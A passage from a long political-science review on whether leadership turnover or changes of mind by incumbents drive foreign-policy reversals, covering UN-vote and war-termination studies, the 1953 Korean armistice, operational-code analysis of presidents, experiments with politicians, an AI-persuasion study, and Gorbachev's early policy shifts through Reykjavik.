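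That is a real problem for a strict structural view, though leaders can show independence fairly easily in UN votes. A small state that depends on American protection can vote against Washington on many resolutions at little risk, but expelling American troops would be much riskier. A similar test using alliances or military spending would be more convincing.

Dreher and Jensen (2013), in *Country or leader?*, found that governments with new rulers supported the United States more on important UN votes between 1985 and 2008. If new leaders were following their own beliefs, we would expect some to move toward Washington and others away from it. That they generally moved toward it suggests a common incentive, perhaps the hope of aid or recognition.

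Smith (2016), in *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly*, found a somewhat different pattern. Turnover made realignment more likely, especially where the leader depended on a small coalition, and countries tended to drift back toward a neutral position relative to the United States, with enemies becoming less hostile and friends less friendly. Smith attributed this to changes in the interests that the leader represents. Part of it might also be arithmetic, because a country that already votes at one extreme has more room to move toward the middle than away from it.

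Other governments may also cause a change that follows turnover. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, by Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith (2004), starts from the idea that states can punish a particular leader instead of a whole country. If a ruler cheats on an agreement, partners stop cooperating until someone else takes over. The new ruler can then restore relations even if the country's interests have not changed. McGillivray and Smith found that turnover disrupted trade mainly when nondemocratic leaders were replaced, and had little effect in democracies.

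Leeds and Mattes, by contrast, found that trade responded to turnover in democracies too. The findings may differ partly because Leeds and Mattes counted only leaders who brought a new coalition, while McGillivray and Smith looked at any change of leader. If partners do respond to the person in office, some of what looks like a new leader's new policy is other countries giving that leader a fresh start.

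Germany shows how easily an outside event can be mistaken for the effect of a new leader. Olaf Scholz became chancellor in December 2021. Mattes had expected little change, because his Social Democrats had also been in the previous government, and she saw little in his first months. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Scholz promised to send Ukraine weapons and raise defense spending to 2% of national income. Someone simply counting policy changes would record a major one in a new chancellor's first year and might attribute it to turnover. Mattes attributed it to the invasion, though she thought domestic constraints had made the change slower and less complete than it first appeared.

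### Leaders who inherit a war

Studies of how wars end address this question more directly than studies of votes or trade. A government that accepts a compromise after insisting on victory has usually changed a goal, and everyone involved can see the losses the old policy caused.

In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Sarah Croco (2011) studied how leaders' responsibility for a war affects the way they end it. She classed leaders as culpable if they were in power when the war began, or if they took over during the war and had political ties to the leader who was. She found that domestic audiences punished culpable leaders for a bad result but were much more forgiving of leaders who had inherited the war without such ties. Culpable leaders therefore have a reason to keep fighting even when the prospects are poor, because settling would bring near-certain punishment and fighting on offers at least a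 small chance of a result they can defend.

Continuing a war can make sense for a leader and still be terrible for the country. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a president who is culpable for the war has a 20% chance of staying in office if she accepts a draw. If she fights for another year, she has a one-in-three chance of victory, which would keep her in office, and will otherwise lose office. Fighting on raises her chance of staying in office from 20% to about 33%. Her successor, who had nothing to do with the war, might have a 70% chance of staying in office after a draw, so he should settle, even if he has the same information and view of the war.

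Croco argued in *Peace at What Price?* (2015) that leaders responsible for a war hold out for better terms, while leaders without that responsibility are freer to accept losses.

However, culpability is difficult to separate from coalitions. Croco counts successors with political ties to the original leader as culpable, so most successors from the same party are culpable and most from the opposition are not. The coding of supporting coalitions divides successors in much the same way, so a peace made by a new opposition leader is still consistent with all the theories.

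The theories disagree about democracies. The coalitions behind successive democratic leaders overlap, so Leeds and Mattes would expect a new leader to bring relatively little change. Under Croco's argument, a new democratic leader has considerable freedom, because voters can tell who started the war and can punish that leader at the next election. Wars may therefore be an exception to the general consistency of democracies, but they are so rare that an average over all years of foreign policy would hardly reflect them.

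Comparisons of old and new leaders can also exaggerate what the new leader contributed. Leaders tend to lose office when a war goes badly, and such wars also tend to end in compromise. If a government falls after a lost battle and its successor asks for peace, the lost battle may explain both events.

### The Korean armistice of 1953

In *Paths to Peace* (2009), Elizabeth Stanley focused on changes in the group that controls a government's war policy, which she called domestic coalition shifts. She thought that governments can stay in a losing or deadlocked war because their leaders prefer war to the available peace, lack accurate information about how the war is going, or feel trapped by what they have already spent and promised. New people in charge may have different preferences, listen to other sources, or feel less bound by old promises.

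Her main case was the Korean War. By the middle of 1951 the front had settled near the 38th parallel, close to where the war had begun a year earlier. Armistice talks started in July 1951 but soon stalled. In 1952 the main remaining dispute was about prisoners of war. The United States refused to send prisoners home against their will, while China and North Korea demanded all of them back. Fighting over small pieces of ground continued during the two years of negotiations.

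Two of the governments then changed leaders within seven weeks. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, succeeded Harry Truman on January 20, 1953, after promising in his campaign to go to Korea. Stalin died of a stroke on March 5. On March 19 the new Soviet leadership decided to seek an end to the war and wrote to Mao and Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader. On March 30 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, proposed that prisoners who did not want to go home should go to a neutral state. The two sides signed the armistice on July 27.

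| Government | Leader in 1953 | Coalition shift, in Stanley's account | Coalition change, under the CHISOLS rules | What it did about the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Eisenhower replaced Truman | Yes | Yes | Kept the demand that prisoners be free to refuse return |
| Soviet Union | Stalin died and a group of his colleagues took over | Yes | No | Decided within two weeks to seek an end |
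| China | Mao stayed | No | No | Gave way on the main point about prisoners |

Stalin's death is the strongest evidence here for the importance of an individual leader. By then, the fighting and the talks in the Korean War had been deadlocked for about 20 months, and he had tolerated this throughout. Kathryn Weathersby's *New Russian Documents on the Korean War* (1995) includes a translation of a June 1951 message in which Stalin told Mao not to hurry. He wrote that a drawn-out war let Chinese troops learn modern warfare and weakened the Truman government. His successors faced almost the same military situation and changed policy in 14 days.

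Stalin's successors were also his close colleagues, from the same party. The rule for single-party regimes would therefore not count their arrival as a coalition change, and a strict reading of Croco's definition would make them culpable because of their ties to Stalin. Both rules would have predicted continuity. Either the rules miss what mattered, as Stanley's account has it, or Stalin's personal preference had been keeping the policy in place.

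It is less clear whether Stalin's successors held different beliefs from his. They may have doubted the war for years and kept quiet, which would have been sensible under Stalin. They also had a new reason to want peace, since none of them was yet secure and a crisis abroad would have been dangerous. The speed of their decision counts against the idea that they learned something new in office, but it doesn't show whether they had always disagreed with Stalin or faced different problems.

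Eisenhower's contribution is harder to judge. He later suggested that hints about using nuclear weapons had made the other side settle, but Zhou had made the main concession several weeks before the best-known hint, which was sent through India in May. Eisenhower also kept Truman's position on prisoners. He did have more freedom than Truman to accept a war without victory. Truman had sent the troops, and Republicans would have attacked him for settling, but they found it much harder to attack a Republican general. That fits Croco's argument, although Truman had already been willing to stop near the existing front line if the prisoner dispute could be resolved.

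Mao, who started China's intervention, stayed in power, yet his government made concessions. This looks like a tactical change, since the war was expensive and the Soviet Union, which he depended on for weapons, now wanted it to end. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, also stayed in power and still wanted to unify the country by force. In June he released about 27,000 prisoners to try to wreck the agreement. He went along with the armistice, without signing it, after the United States offered him a defense treaty. A new leader in one country thus led incumbents in others to change tactics.

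### Deaths in office

Stalin's death is useful to researchers because the war did not cause it. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken turned this idea into a general test, using 57 leaders who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents since the Second World War. Elections and coups often happen because conditions are changing, but the timing of a heart attack has little to do with those conditions. If circumstances determine what a country does, nothing much should change when its leader suddenly dies.

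They compared economic growth in the years before and after each death, and tested whether it changed more than it normally does over similar periods. It did in autocracies, but they found no clear effect in democracies. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation improvement in leader quality raised annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which is a very large effect.

This is better evidence against a purely structural view than any comparison of ordinary successions. But it measures economic growth, and a leader who can ruin an economy may still be unable to escape a military threat. The method also can't separate the effects of the leader's beliefs, skill and coalition, because all three may change when the leader dies. And leaders who die naturally in office tend to be old, so the results may apply less well to the replacement of younger rulers.

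Jones and Olken addressed security more directly in *Hit or Miss?* (2009), which compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed. Small accidents often decide whether the leader dies. In November 1939, for instance, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall minutes before a bomb exploded. Using attempts from 1875 to 2004, they found that killing an autocrat tended to move the country toward democracy. The effects on war were more limited and concerned the intensity of small-scale conflicts. This suggests that results about growth or institutions may not apply to war and peace.

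### How conversions disappear into the data

These datasets lack information about leaders' beliefs, which limits the study of incumbents more than the study of newcomers because incumbents are the comparison group.

Suppose a prime minister sends soldiers to guard a neighbor's border province, then brings them home in her fourth year because she has concluded that garrisons provoke raids. A typical dataset would record the same leader, the same coalition and a large change in policy. It would record the same thing if she still believed in garrisons but voters had forced her to withdraw the soldiers. A researcher using UN votes to measure policy could not confidently distinguish either case from noise.

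Her withdrawal would also make new leaders look less important. The 38% figure compares movement under new leaders with movement in ordinary years, so every reversal by an incumbent raises the baseline. A small coefficient for new leaders could therefore mean either that neither new leaders nor incumbents change policy much, or that both change it a great deal.

Some incumbents reverse policy because they fear being replaced. A president who expects a war to lose her the next election may end it before the vote. This would be coded as a reversal by an incumbent, although she acted because she was likely to be replaced. Advocates who had spent years persuading the opposition would have contributed to the reversal even though their candidate never took office.

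The Soviet case combines several of these problems. The data would show a new leader but no change of coalition in 1985, and no change of either in the following years, when Soviet policy changed most. A yearly count would therefore place most of the reversal in years without a new leader or coalition, whether Gorbachev took office with his new beliefs or acquired them later.

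## Measured beliefs in office and experiments with politicians

Votes and wars show what leaders did, but not whether their beliefs changed. Since sitting presidents won't answer regular questionnaires, some political scientists use the frequent speeches of heads of government to measure a leader's operational code, meaning the leader's beliefs about the political world and how to act in it. Alexander George divided the operational code into ten questions. Five are about the world, such as whether politics is mostly harmony or conflict and how predictable the future is. The other five are about action, such as which strategy works best and how to handle risk.

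### Turning speeches into scores

In *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*, Walker, Schafer and Young (1999) described a method for coding speeches by their verbs. Coders pick out each statement in a speech that describes someone doing something. They note whether the actor is the speaker's side or someone else, and whether the action is cooperative or hostile. They place the action on a scale: +3 for a reward, +2 for a promise, +1 for an appeal or an expression of support, −1 for opposition or resistance, −2 for a threat and −3 for a punishment. Coders trained for about six hours, until they agreed on 90% of their judgments.

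Suppose the prime minister who sent soldiers to guard a neighbor's border province gives a speech about the mission. Her statements about others might include "The militia attacked our patrol," which would score −3, and "our allies promised us helicopters," which would score +2. "We support the governor" would count toward a separate set of scores for how she herself prefers to act.

The index measures how friendly or hostile the world looks to a leader. It is the share of her statements about others that are positive minus the share that are negative. If 60 of her 100 statements about others are positive and 40 are negative, she scores 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20. Scores range from −1, for a leader who describes only hostile acts by others, to +1.

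Another index estimates how optimistic she is about achieving her basic political values by averaging the scale values of the same statements and dividing by three. If all 60 positive statements are expressions of support (+1) and all 40 negative ones describe attacks (−3), the average is (60 − 120) / 100 = −0.60, and the index is −0.20. She would score as rather pessimistic even though she sees more friendly acts than hostile ones, because the hostile acts are much more severe.

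The obvious weakness of scoring speeches is that politicians give them to persuade people and often don't write them. If the prime minister addresses a conference of donors, she will talk more about their generosity, and her score might temporarily rise to +0.50. Walker and colleagues did not try to separate what a president believed from what advisers and audiences expected to hear, and treated the result as the operational code of the whole administration.

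That is a sensible choice for predicting policy, but it makes it hard to tell whether a leader has really changed their mind. A new speechwriter could change the scores. So could a tactical change of policy, since a leader who gives way to pressure still has to defend the new policy in public.

### American presidents from Carter to George W. Bush

*Systematic Procedures for Operational Code Analysis* (Walker, Schafer and Young, 1998) introduced the scoring system with a study of Jimmy Carter. For his first three years as president, his view of the political world and his approach to acting in it were consistent across issues. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, his descriptions of the Soviet Union and others, and his proposals for dealing with them, showed statistically significant shifts. His support for human rights did not change.

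Carter himself described something similar, telling an ABC interviewer that one week had changed his opinion of the Russians more drastically than the previous two and a half years. This fits Jervis's suggestion that people are more likely to rethink when the evidence arrives all at once. If human rights were among Carter's basic aims, it also fits Tetlock's expectation that such aims change last. But 1980 was an election year, and a president who had long distrusted Moscow might have said much the same to explain a tougher policy. The interview was as public as the speeches, so it can't settle whether his opinion had really changed.

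The later study, of George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton, found much less change. Walker and colleagues randomly sampled 12 speeches from Bush's four years in office and 8 from Clinton's first three, each at least 1,500 words long. They tested whether the scores differed between years and whether they drifted with time in office. Bush described a more hostile world in 1991, the year of the Gulf War, than in his other years. Both men described the world as more predictable later in their terms, but little else changed.

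Even these few changes may be partly due to chance. With 16 scores, two presidents and two kinds of test, there were 64 tests in all. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would show a change by chance alone, and the article reports four. But about three speeches a year is a very small sample, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate change of mind.

Charles Kupchan argued that leaders adjust their beliefs readily when their state is secure and are more likely to cling to them when it is vulnerable. Bush's scores barely moved, even though the Soviet Union dissolved during his term and the United States was very secure after the Cold War. Carter's scores moved when relations with Moscow had become more dangerous. Neither result is what we would expect from Kupchan's theory, but three presidents are too few to reject it.

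Bush and Clinton had very similar profiles, although Clinton measured as somewhat more cooperative and flexible. Replacing a president with one from the other party therefore changed the measured beliefs only modestly. Those beliefs affected American behavior more when the United States had the stronger position and no vital or strategic interest at stake. A president's outlook may therefore matter less in a grave crisis than it did in a case such as Haiti.

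*Stability and Change in Belief Systems* (Renshon 2008) compares George W. Bush's operational code in four phases: just before the presidency; the months in office before September 11, 2001; the six months after the attacks; and his last year as president. Renshon chose these phases with the causes of belief change in mind. Bush took on a new role between the first and second, experienced the shock of the attacks between the second and third, and lived with the results of his own policies for several years between the third and fourth. Scholars now cite Renshon, among others, for the view that a new role, a traumatic event or learning can each change a leader.

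The comparison around September 11 is the easiest of the three to interpret because so little time separates the two phases. Still, the attacks may have changed Bush's beliefs, but they also changed his audience overnight. The last comparison is much harder to interpret because by 2008 Bush had fought two wars, his party had lost control of Congress, and he had replaced his defense secretary. A change in his speeches over that period could reflect learning, pressure or different advisers.

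### Communist leaders at the end of the Cold War

Leaders of communist states all faced the same upheaval in the late 1980s, so comparing them is a rough test of whether similar pressure produces similar beliefs. Malici's *When Leaders Learn and When They Don't* compares Gorbachev with Kim Il Sung of North Korea. In Gorbachev's first year, his operational code was largely the same as his predecessors'. From 1987 on, he described the world as significantly more cooperative.

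Taken at face value, these scores mean that Gorbachev changed his mind after he took office, which would make him a case of both turnover and conversion. However, a new general secretary who owed his job to the old Politburo had good reason to sound like its members at first. Caution could explain why his scores stayed flat in the first year, and only private evidence can show whether it does.

Kim's speeches between 1980 and 1986 described a hostile world. As North Korea became more isolated between 1987 and 1990, he expressed less confidence in punishment as a tactic and in his ability to control events, but he still viewed the world in terms of conflict. This looks like a change in the bottom layer of Tetlock's scheme but not the top. Malici and Malici (2005), in *The Operational Codes of Fidel Castro and Kim Il Sung*, also found little change in either leader's basic outlook, although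 Cuba and North Korea both lost Soviet support.

Gorbachev, Castro and Kim all relied on the same collapsing bloc, but they did not all draw the same conclusion from its troubles. This is only limited evidence against the idea that circumstances dictate what leaders believe, because their circumstances differed. Gorbachev led a superpower that could negotiate a settlement with Washington as an equal, while Castro and Kim led small states whose governments Washington would have been glad to see fall. A very negative score for either of them might be a fairly accurate description of his situation, so it doesn't show that he failed to learn.

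### Beliefs that presidents brought with them

Elizabeth Saunders avoided the problem of official speeches by examining what presidents thought before they took office. Her book *Leaders at War* (2011) adds Dwight Eisenhower to her earlier comparison of Kennedy and Johnson. She concluded that Eisenhower saw threats much as Johnson did.

The timing of leaders' beliefs matters most for the question of turnover. As early as 1946, Kennedy traced threats to how other states were organized at home, and this view was clear by his travels in the Middle East and Asia in 1951, a decade before he became president. Johnson, while still vice president, disagreed with Kennedy's approach to Vietnam. In office, Eisenhower tolerated brutal and corrupt allies as long as they were anticommunist, and sent troops to Lebanon to shore up American credibility without trying to remake the country. Kennedy worried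 that poverty and authoritarian rule would make such allies easy for communists to subvert, and pressed for reform.

In *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 8* (Logevall, MacDonald and colleagues, 2012), a long discussion of the book, the political scientist Dan Reiter raised two objections. One was that Saunders had not explained where the beliefs came from. All three men had lived through the Second World War, after which the United States turned Germany and Japan into peaceful democracies. If experience forms beliefs, all three should have shared Kennedy's view. Party doesn't explain the difference, since Kennedy and Johnson were both Democrats, and neither does military service, since all three had served in the war.

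Saunders replied that explaining where beliefs come from was a separate project. Leaders seemed to reach the same belief by several independent routes, which she considered an advantage because it suggested that the beliefs were not just a stand-in for some deeper cause she had missed. That is a fair defense of the book, but the gap Reiter identified is still a problem for anyone trying to persuade future leaders. If party and background are poor guides, an advocate has to find out what each candidate thinks. Even an advocate who knows that a belief formed 15 years before the presidency would still not know how to instill it.

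Reiter also objected that Saunders was trying to explain whether an intervention aimed to transform the target's institutions, which is a poor guide to how large or destructive it will be. Kennedy's plans for Vietnam were transformative but fairly small, while Johnson's were neither transformative nor small. Reiter cited research suggesting that the risk of destabilizing a country depends on whether the intervener removes its leader rather than on whether it tries to transform institutions.

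In reply, Saunders pointed out that the two kinds of intervention need different preparation. In 2003, the United States prepared to remove the top layer of Iraq's government quickly. When the goal became nation-building, strategy and capabilities took several years to adapt. The kind of intervention is therefore an important outcome, and a switch between the two would count as a reversal on Hermann's scale. But her evidence is weaker on the separate decision to go to war. Paul MacDonald, another reviewer, thought that beliefs shaped the form of an intervention more than whether one happened. In his view, the size of the crisis and the feasibility of acting were as important as beliefs in explaining why Eisenhower intervened in Lebanon but not in Iraq.

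MacDonald and the historian Thomas Schwartz also questioned the comparison between Kennedy and Johnson over Vietnam. By the spring of 1965, seven more regiments of North Vietnamese regulars had moved south, so Johnson faced a different war from Kennedy's. Saunders accepted this and described beliefs as "a thumb on the scale." Her best answer is that Johnson raised his objections as vice president, before the war had changed, which supports the claim that he would have avoided Kennedy's methods in any case.

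Schwartz also argued that Kennedy's enthusiasm for reform declined in office, and that by 1963 he was increasingly willing to accept military regimes in Latin America. If Schwartz is right, Kennedy's policy moved away from his early belief within three years. He may have changed his mind, or decided that preventing another communist government in the region was more urgent. Either way, beliefs that leaders already hold can lose much of their influence on policy after they take office.

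### Experiments with mayors, councillors and legislators

Studies of speeches and archives can't isolate the effect of evidence on a leader, because too much else changes at the same time. Researchers can isolate it in experiments by randomly choosing who receives the evidence. But these experiments include only politicians who have the time and willingness to take part, which rules out nearly all heads of government.

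The most encouraging results come from two experiments in Brazil that covered 2,150 municipalities, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and revised their beliefs when they learned them. They placed more value on studies with larger samples. In the other, researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters.

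The second experiment is unusually valuable because it measured what governments did as well as what politicians said they believed. The effect was 10 percentage points, so for every 100 mayors who received the information, about ten adopted the policy who otherwise would not have. The other 90 either would have sent letters anyway or still didn't send them. Reminder letters are also among the easiest policies to accept, because they cost little and bring in money, and few mayors' careers would have depended on opposing them.

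Danish local politicians did much worse with a subject that divides left and right. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports survey experiments in which 954 of them had to interpret simple information about the performance of public and private service providers. Their existing attitudes toward the private sector strongly affected how they read the numbers, even though the correct answer did not depend on politics.

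Baekgaard and colleagues had expected that more evidence would eventually overcome this bias, but the influence of prior attitudes grew when they supplied more. This is a problem for the advice one might draw from Jervis, that an adviser should save up contrary evidence and present it together. The experiment doesn't refute him, because a few extra figures in a survey are very different from the invasion of Afghanistan, and a councillor who misreads them loses nothing. But it does suggest that a longer briefing won't change minds the way a shock can.

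Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found that policymakers revised their estimates of a program more when results were better than they had expected than when results were worse. If this applies to security, the prime minister would respond more to a year's fall in raids than to an equal rise.

Another experiment is directly relevant to leaders who have already committed to a policy. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with ordinary citizens. The politicians were more prone to escalate their commitment, that is, to keep investing in a course of action because they had already put resources into it. They also more strongly preferred whichever option the researchers described as the status quo.

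These experiments support the argument that culpable leaders are slow to reverse policy. Croco argues that such leaders fear punishment by voters, but the politicians in these experiments faced hypothetical choices for which no voter would punish them. Their reluctance to cut losses therefore seems to be partly a habit of mind, perhaps because persistent people are more likely to win office or because political life rewards persistence. A prime minister who felt completely safe from voters might still keep the garrison in place for longer than the evidence justified.

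### AI systems against expert persuaders

In all these experiments, politicians read or heard fixed information. A skilled persuader can also answer objections and choose the argument that suits the listener. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested such persuasion by both AI systems and people in the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 members of the public recruited online.

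In the main experiments, each participant rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with one of ten stances on British policy, had a text conversation with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

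Some of the human persuaders had finished near the top of a tournament with 1,154 entrants, some were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and others were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second round, 43 of them practiced against the AI system that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place.

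| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they caused (points) | Further shift caused by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems' advantage appears to come from the volume of information they supplied. They wrote 294 words per reply on average, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims.

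The result also held in another experiment with a small but real decision, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and an AI system increased them by 21.3 pence.

These results are impressive, but they don't show that an AI system could change a head of government's mind about security. The participants had no responsibility for the policies they discussed. None of them had started a war or promised parliament that one would succeed, and none depended on a party that would object if they changed their minds. They had also agreed to have these conversations for pay. A busy prime minister may never spend 14 minutes arguing by text with a stranger, and would probably have officials check any striking claim before acting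 on it.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A reversal in security policy can take a government years to carry out, so a leader would have to hold the new belief much longer than most of these participants did. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

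In a study of AI persuasion, 48% of participants who had opposed a stance supported it after talking to an AI system, and conversations with more claims were more persuasive. This is harder to reconcile with the Danish experiments, in which politicians relied more on their prior attitudes when they received more evidence. A conversation may work better than a page of figures because the persuader can respond to each doubt. Politicians' firmer views and greater knowledge of the issues may also matter. In the AI study, the systems' advantage over humans was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about an issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). Testing the same kind of dialogue on serving politicians would help to decide between these explanations.

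### From local officials to heads of government

Some of these findings probably apply to national leaders better than others. The tendency to read evidence in light of existing attitudes is widespread, and Danish researchers found it in politicians who made real decisions about local services. There is no obvious reason national leaders would be free of it. Saunders lists overconfidence in their own area of expertise as a trait that can distinguish foreign policy elites from other people, so a president with decades of experience may be even harder to persuade than a councillor.

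The stubbornness that Sheffer and colleagues measured in politicians may have less to do with holding office than it seems. In a meta-analysis that Saunders describes, Joshua Kertzer found that some apparent differences between elites and the public come from demographic characteristics such as age and education. This hardly matters for a prediction about presidents, because they tend to share those characteristics with other elites.

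The Brazilian result on adoption is the least likely to transfer to security policy. Researchers could tell mayors what reminder letters do because governments had tried them on large numbers of taxpayers and compared the results. No one can run such a trial on alliances or garrisons. Security briefings usually rely on a few dissimilar past cases and intelligence about an opponent who may be trying to deceive. A mayor can also adopt a letter with a small budget and a signature, while a prime minister who wants to withdraw soldiers has to deal with allies, the defense ministry and her party.

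Saunders also warns that the same person may behave quite differently in a new job because the incentives change. A mayor who readily accepted advice on taxes might resist advice on a war as president, when admitting an error could end her career. This limits what we can learn from a politician's early record. It also makes experiments on today's local officials weak evidence even about those who later lead their countries.

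Still, heads of government don't have firm views about everything. As Saunders notes, most recent American presidents took office with little foreign policy experience, and even elites don't pay attention to every issue. A president who has never had to defend a position on a subject in public is more like the Brazilian mayors than the Danish councillors. A briefing might then shape the president's first real opinion instead of competing with an old one. It is less likely to do so once the president has announced a policy and begun to commit money and authority to it.

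## Gorbachev and the Soviet reversal of 1985 to 1989

Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary of the Communist Party, the most powerful post in the Soviet Union, in March 1985. The post put him in charge of the nuclear arsenal, but he had made his career in an agricultural region and knew very little about nuclear weapons. According to the historian Vladislav Zubok, writing in Boston Review, he first dealt with the subject after joining the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, as a full member about five years earlier. Even then, the sitting general secretary and the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, kept the details to themselves. Ustinov died in December 1984, a few months before Gorbachev took over.

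By February 1989, Gorbachev had agreed to destroy an entire class of missiles, promised to cut the armed forces by 500,000 men and brought the army home from Afghanistan. He had also stopped describing world politics as a struggle between classes. On Hermann's scale, he had changed the means, goals and orientation of Soviet foreign policy. Very little of this happened in his first year, so the order of events helps show which beliefs he brought with him and which he formed in office.

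### A new leader with mostly old policies

Gorbachev came to power with some new ideas. *Gorbachev's Foreign Policy*, by Anatoli Cherniaev, reports that in December 1984 he told Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, that the nuclear age required "new political thinking". Cherniaev became Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant in February 1986 and stayed loyal to him, so he was close to events but is hardly neutral. He reports that Gorbachev argued at the first Central Committee meeting he chaired that the country could not reform at home while keeping its traditional foreign policy, because only disarmament would free enough resources to rebuild the economy. When East European leaders came to Moscow for the funeral of Konstantin Chernenko, his predecessor, Gorbachev promised them that the Soviet Union would stop interfering in their affairs.

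Gorbachev's earlier public record was much more orthodox. The Nation's *Mikhail Gorbachev’s New Thinking* recounts that in 1968 he denounced the Prague Spring, the Czechoslovak reform movement that Soviet tanks soon crushed, and urged Moscow to defend socialism there. An ambitious party official could hardly have said anything else. In *Political learning by doing*, Stein is wary of a study that classed his speeches as traditionalist until March 1985 and reformist afterward. She notes that Soviet politicians were so tightly constrained that his earlier speeches are not valid evidence of how he thought.

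Gorbachev's most important decision of 1985 was to replace Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister since 1957, with Eduard Shevardnadze in July. Shevardnadze was the party leader in Georgia and had almost no diplomatic experience. Cherniaev says that once Shevardnadze had appointed new deputies, the diplomats stopped resisting the new course, though some kept their old rigid habits. Gorbachev could make this change without a worked-out foreign policy because the power to appoint people came with his job.

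The policies themselves changed more slowly. Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985, but for the rest of the year he mainly tried to revive arms talks with the United States, which the Politburo already wanted. At a summit in Geneva in November, he and Ronald Reagan declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Zubok writes that the Politburo had agreed on this since the 1970s, before Gorbachev took power, although one of Reagan's advisers took the declaration for a major reversal of Soviet policy.

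The Geneva summit did not improve Gorbachev's opinion of Reagan much either. He told a small circle that Reagan would make a good neighbor at a country house but was a dismal political partner.

### Chernobyl and Reykjavik

On New Year's Eve 1985, Gorbachev met the Soviet arms negotiators and asked them for fresh ideas. Working apart from the others, Georgy Kornienko of the foreign ministry and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, proposed a complete plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. Gorbachev approved the plan and announced it on January 15, 1986. Western governments mostly treated it as a political maneuver, and many Soviet officials were just as cynical.

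Members of the old guard, as well as reformers, contributed to the Soviet reversal. The plan to abolish nuclear weapons originated with Kornienko and Akhromeyev, who believed in strict parity with the United States and later resisted Gorbachev's concessions. Zubok explains that they could still support abolition because they thought the United States needed nuclear weapons for its goals around the world and the Soviet Union did not.

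Gorbachev's thinking was still mixed. In his February 1986 report to the party congress, he described a world divided between capitalism and socialism, but added that all its parts depended on one another. In March he suggested to the Politburo that perhaps they should stop being afraid of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned missile defense based partly in space. Yet he treated it as a serious threat for the rest of the year.

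A nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986. The government had to mobilize troops and resettle people on a scale that reminded many officials of the Second World War. Shevardnadze later said that the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes." In May, Gorbachev privately told senior diplomats that neither side could win a world war or an arms race. He also accepted on-site inspections of conventional forces, which the Soviet Union had never done before.

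Chernobyl was in most respects an external shock, although it happened inside the Soviet Union, and it provided the sudden evidence that Jervis's argument requires. But it did not start the reversal, because the abolition plan was already three months old and Gorbachev had begun to question the fear of SDI. A more traditional leader might also have drawn a different conclusion from the accident, blaming the engineers and tightening secrecy. Gorbachev used it to challenge the heroic image of Soviet nuclear power that had helped to justify the arms buildup.

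In August 1986 Gorbachev proposed an emergency summit with Reagan, which took place at Reykjavik in October. Without consulting the military, he decided to leave British and French nuclear forces out of the count. He also offered to halve Soviet intercontinental missiles, including the heaviest ones, which would have meant larger cuts for the Soviet side than for the American. Soviet policy had been to match the combined forces of all the country's nuclear opponents, so these offers abandoned a security goal as well as a bargaining position.

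At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on more disarmament in two days than all their predecessors combined. Reagan suggested eliminating nuclear weapons by 1996, and Gorbachev accepted on condition that the United States give up plans to test parts of its missile defense system, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), in space. Reagan refused, and the summit collapsed. Gorbachev had insisted on negotiating all the issues as a single package, with no agreement on any of them until SDI was settled. Zubok thinks the summit would have ended well if Gorbachev had proposed only an agreement on intermediate-range missiles.

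Accounts of what Gorbachev learned at Reykjavik don't quite agree. His aide Cherniaev says Gorbachev first saw Reagan as a trustworthy partner there. But Zubok quotes Gorbachev telling the Politburo afterward that Reagan "appears to be a liar" and could not control his own people. Gorbachev may have adjusted his language to please colleagues who distrusted the Americans. Cherniaev, looking back, may also have dated the change of mind too early.

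### The missile treaty and the speech at the United Nations

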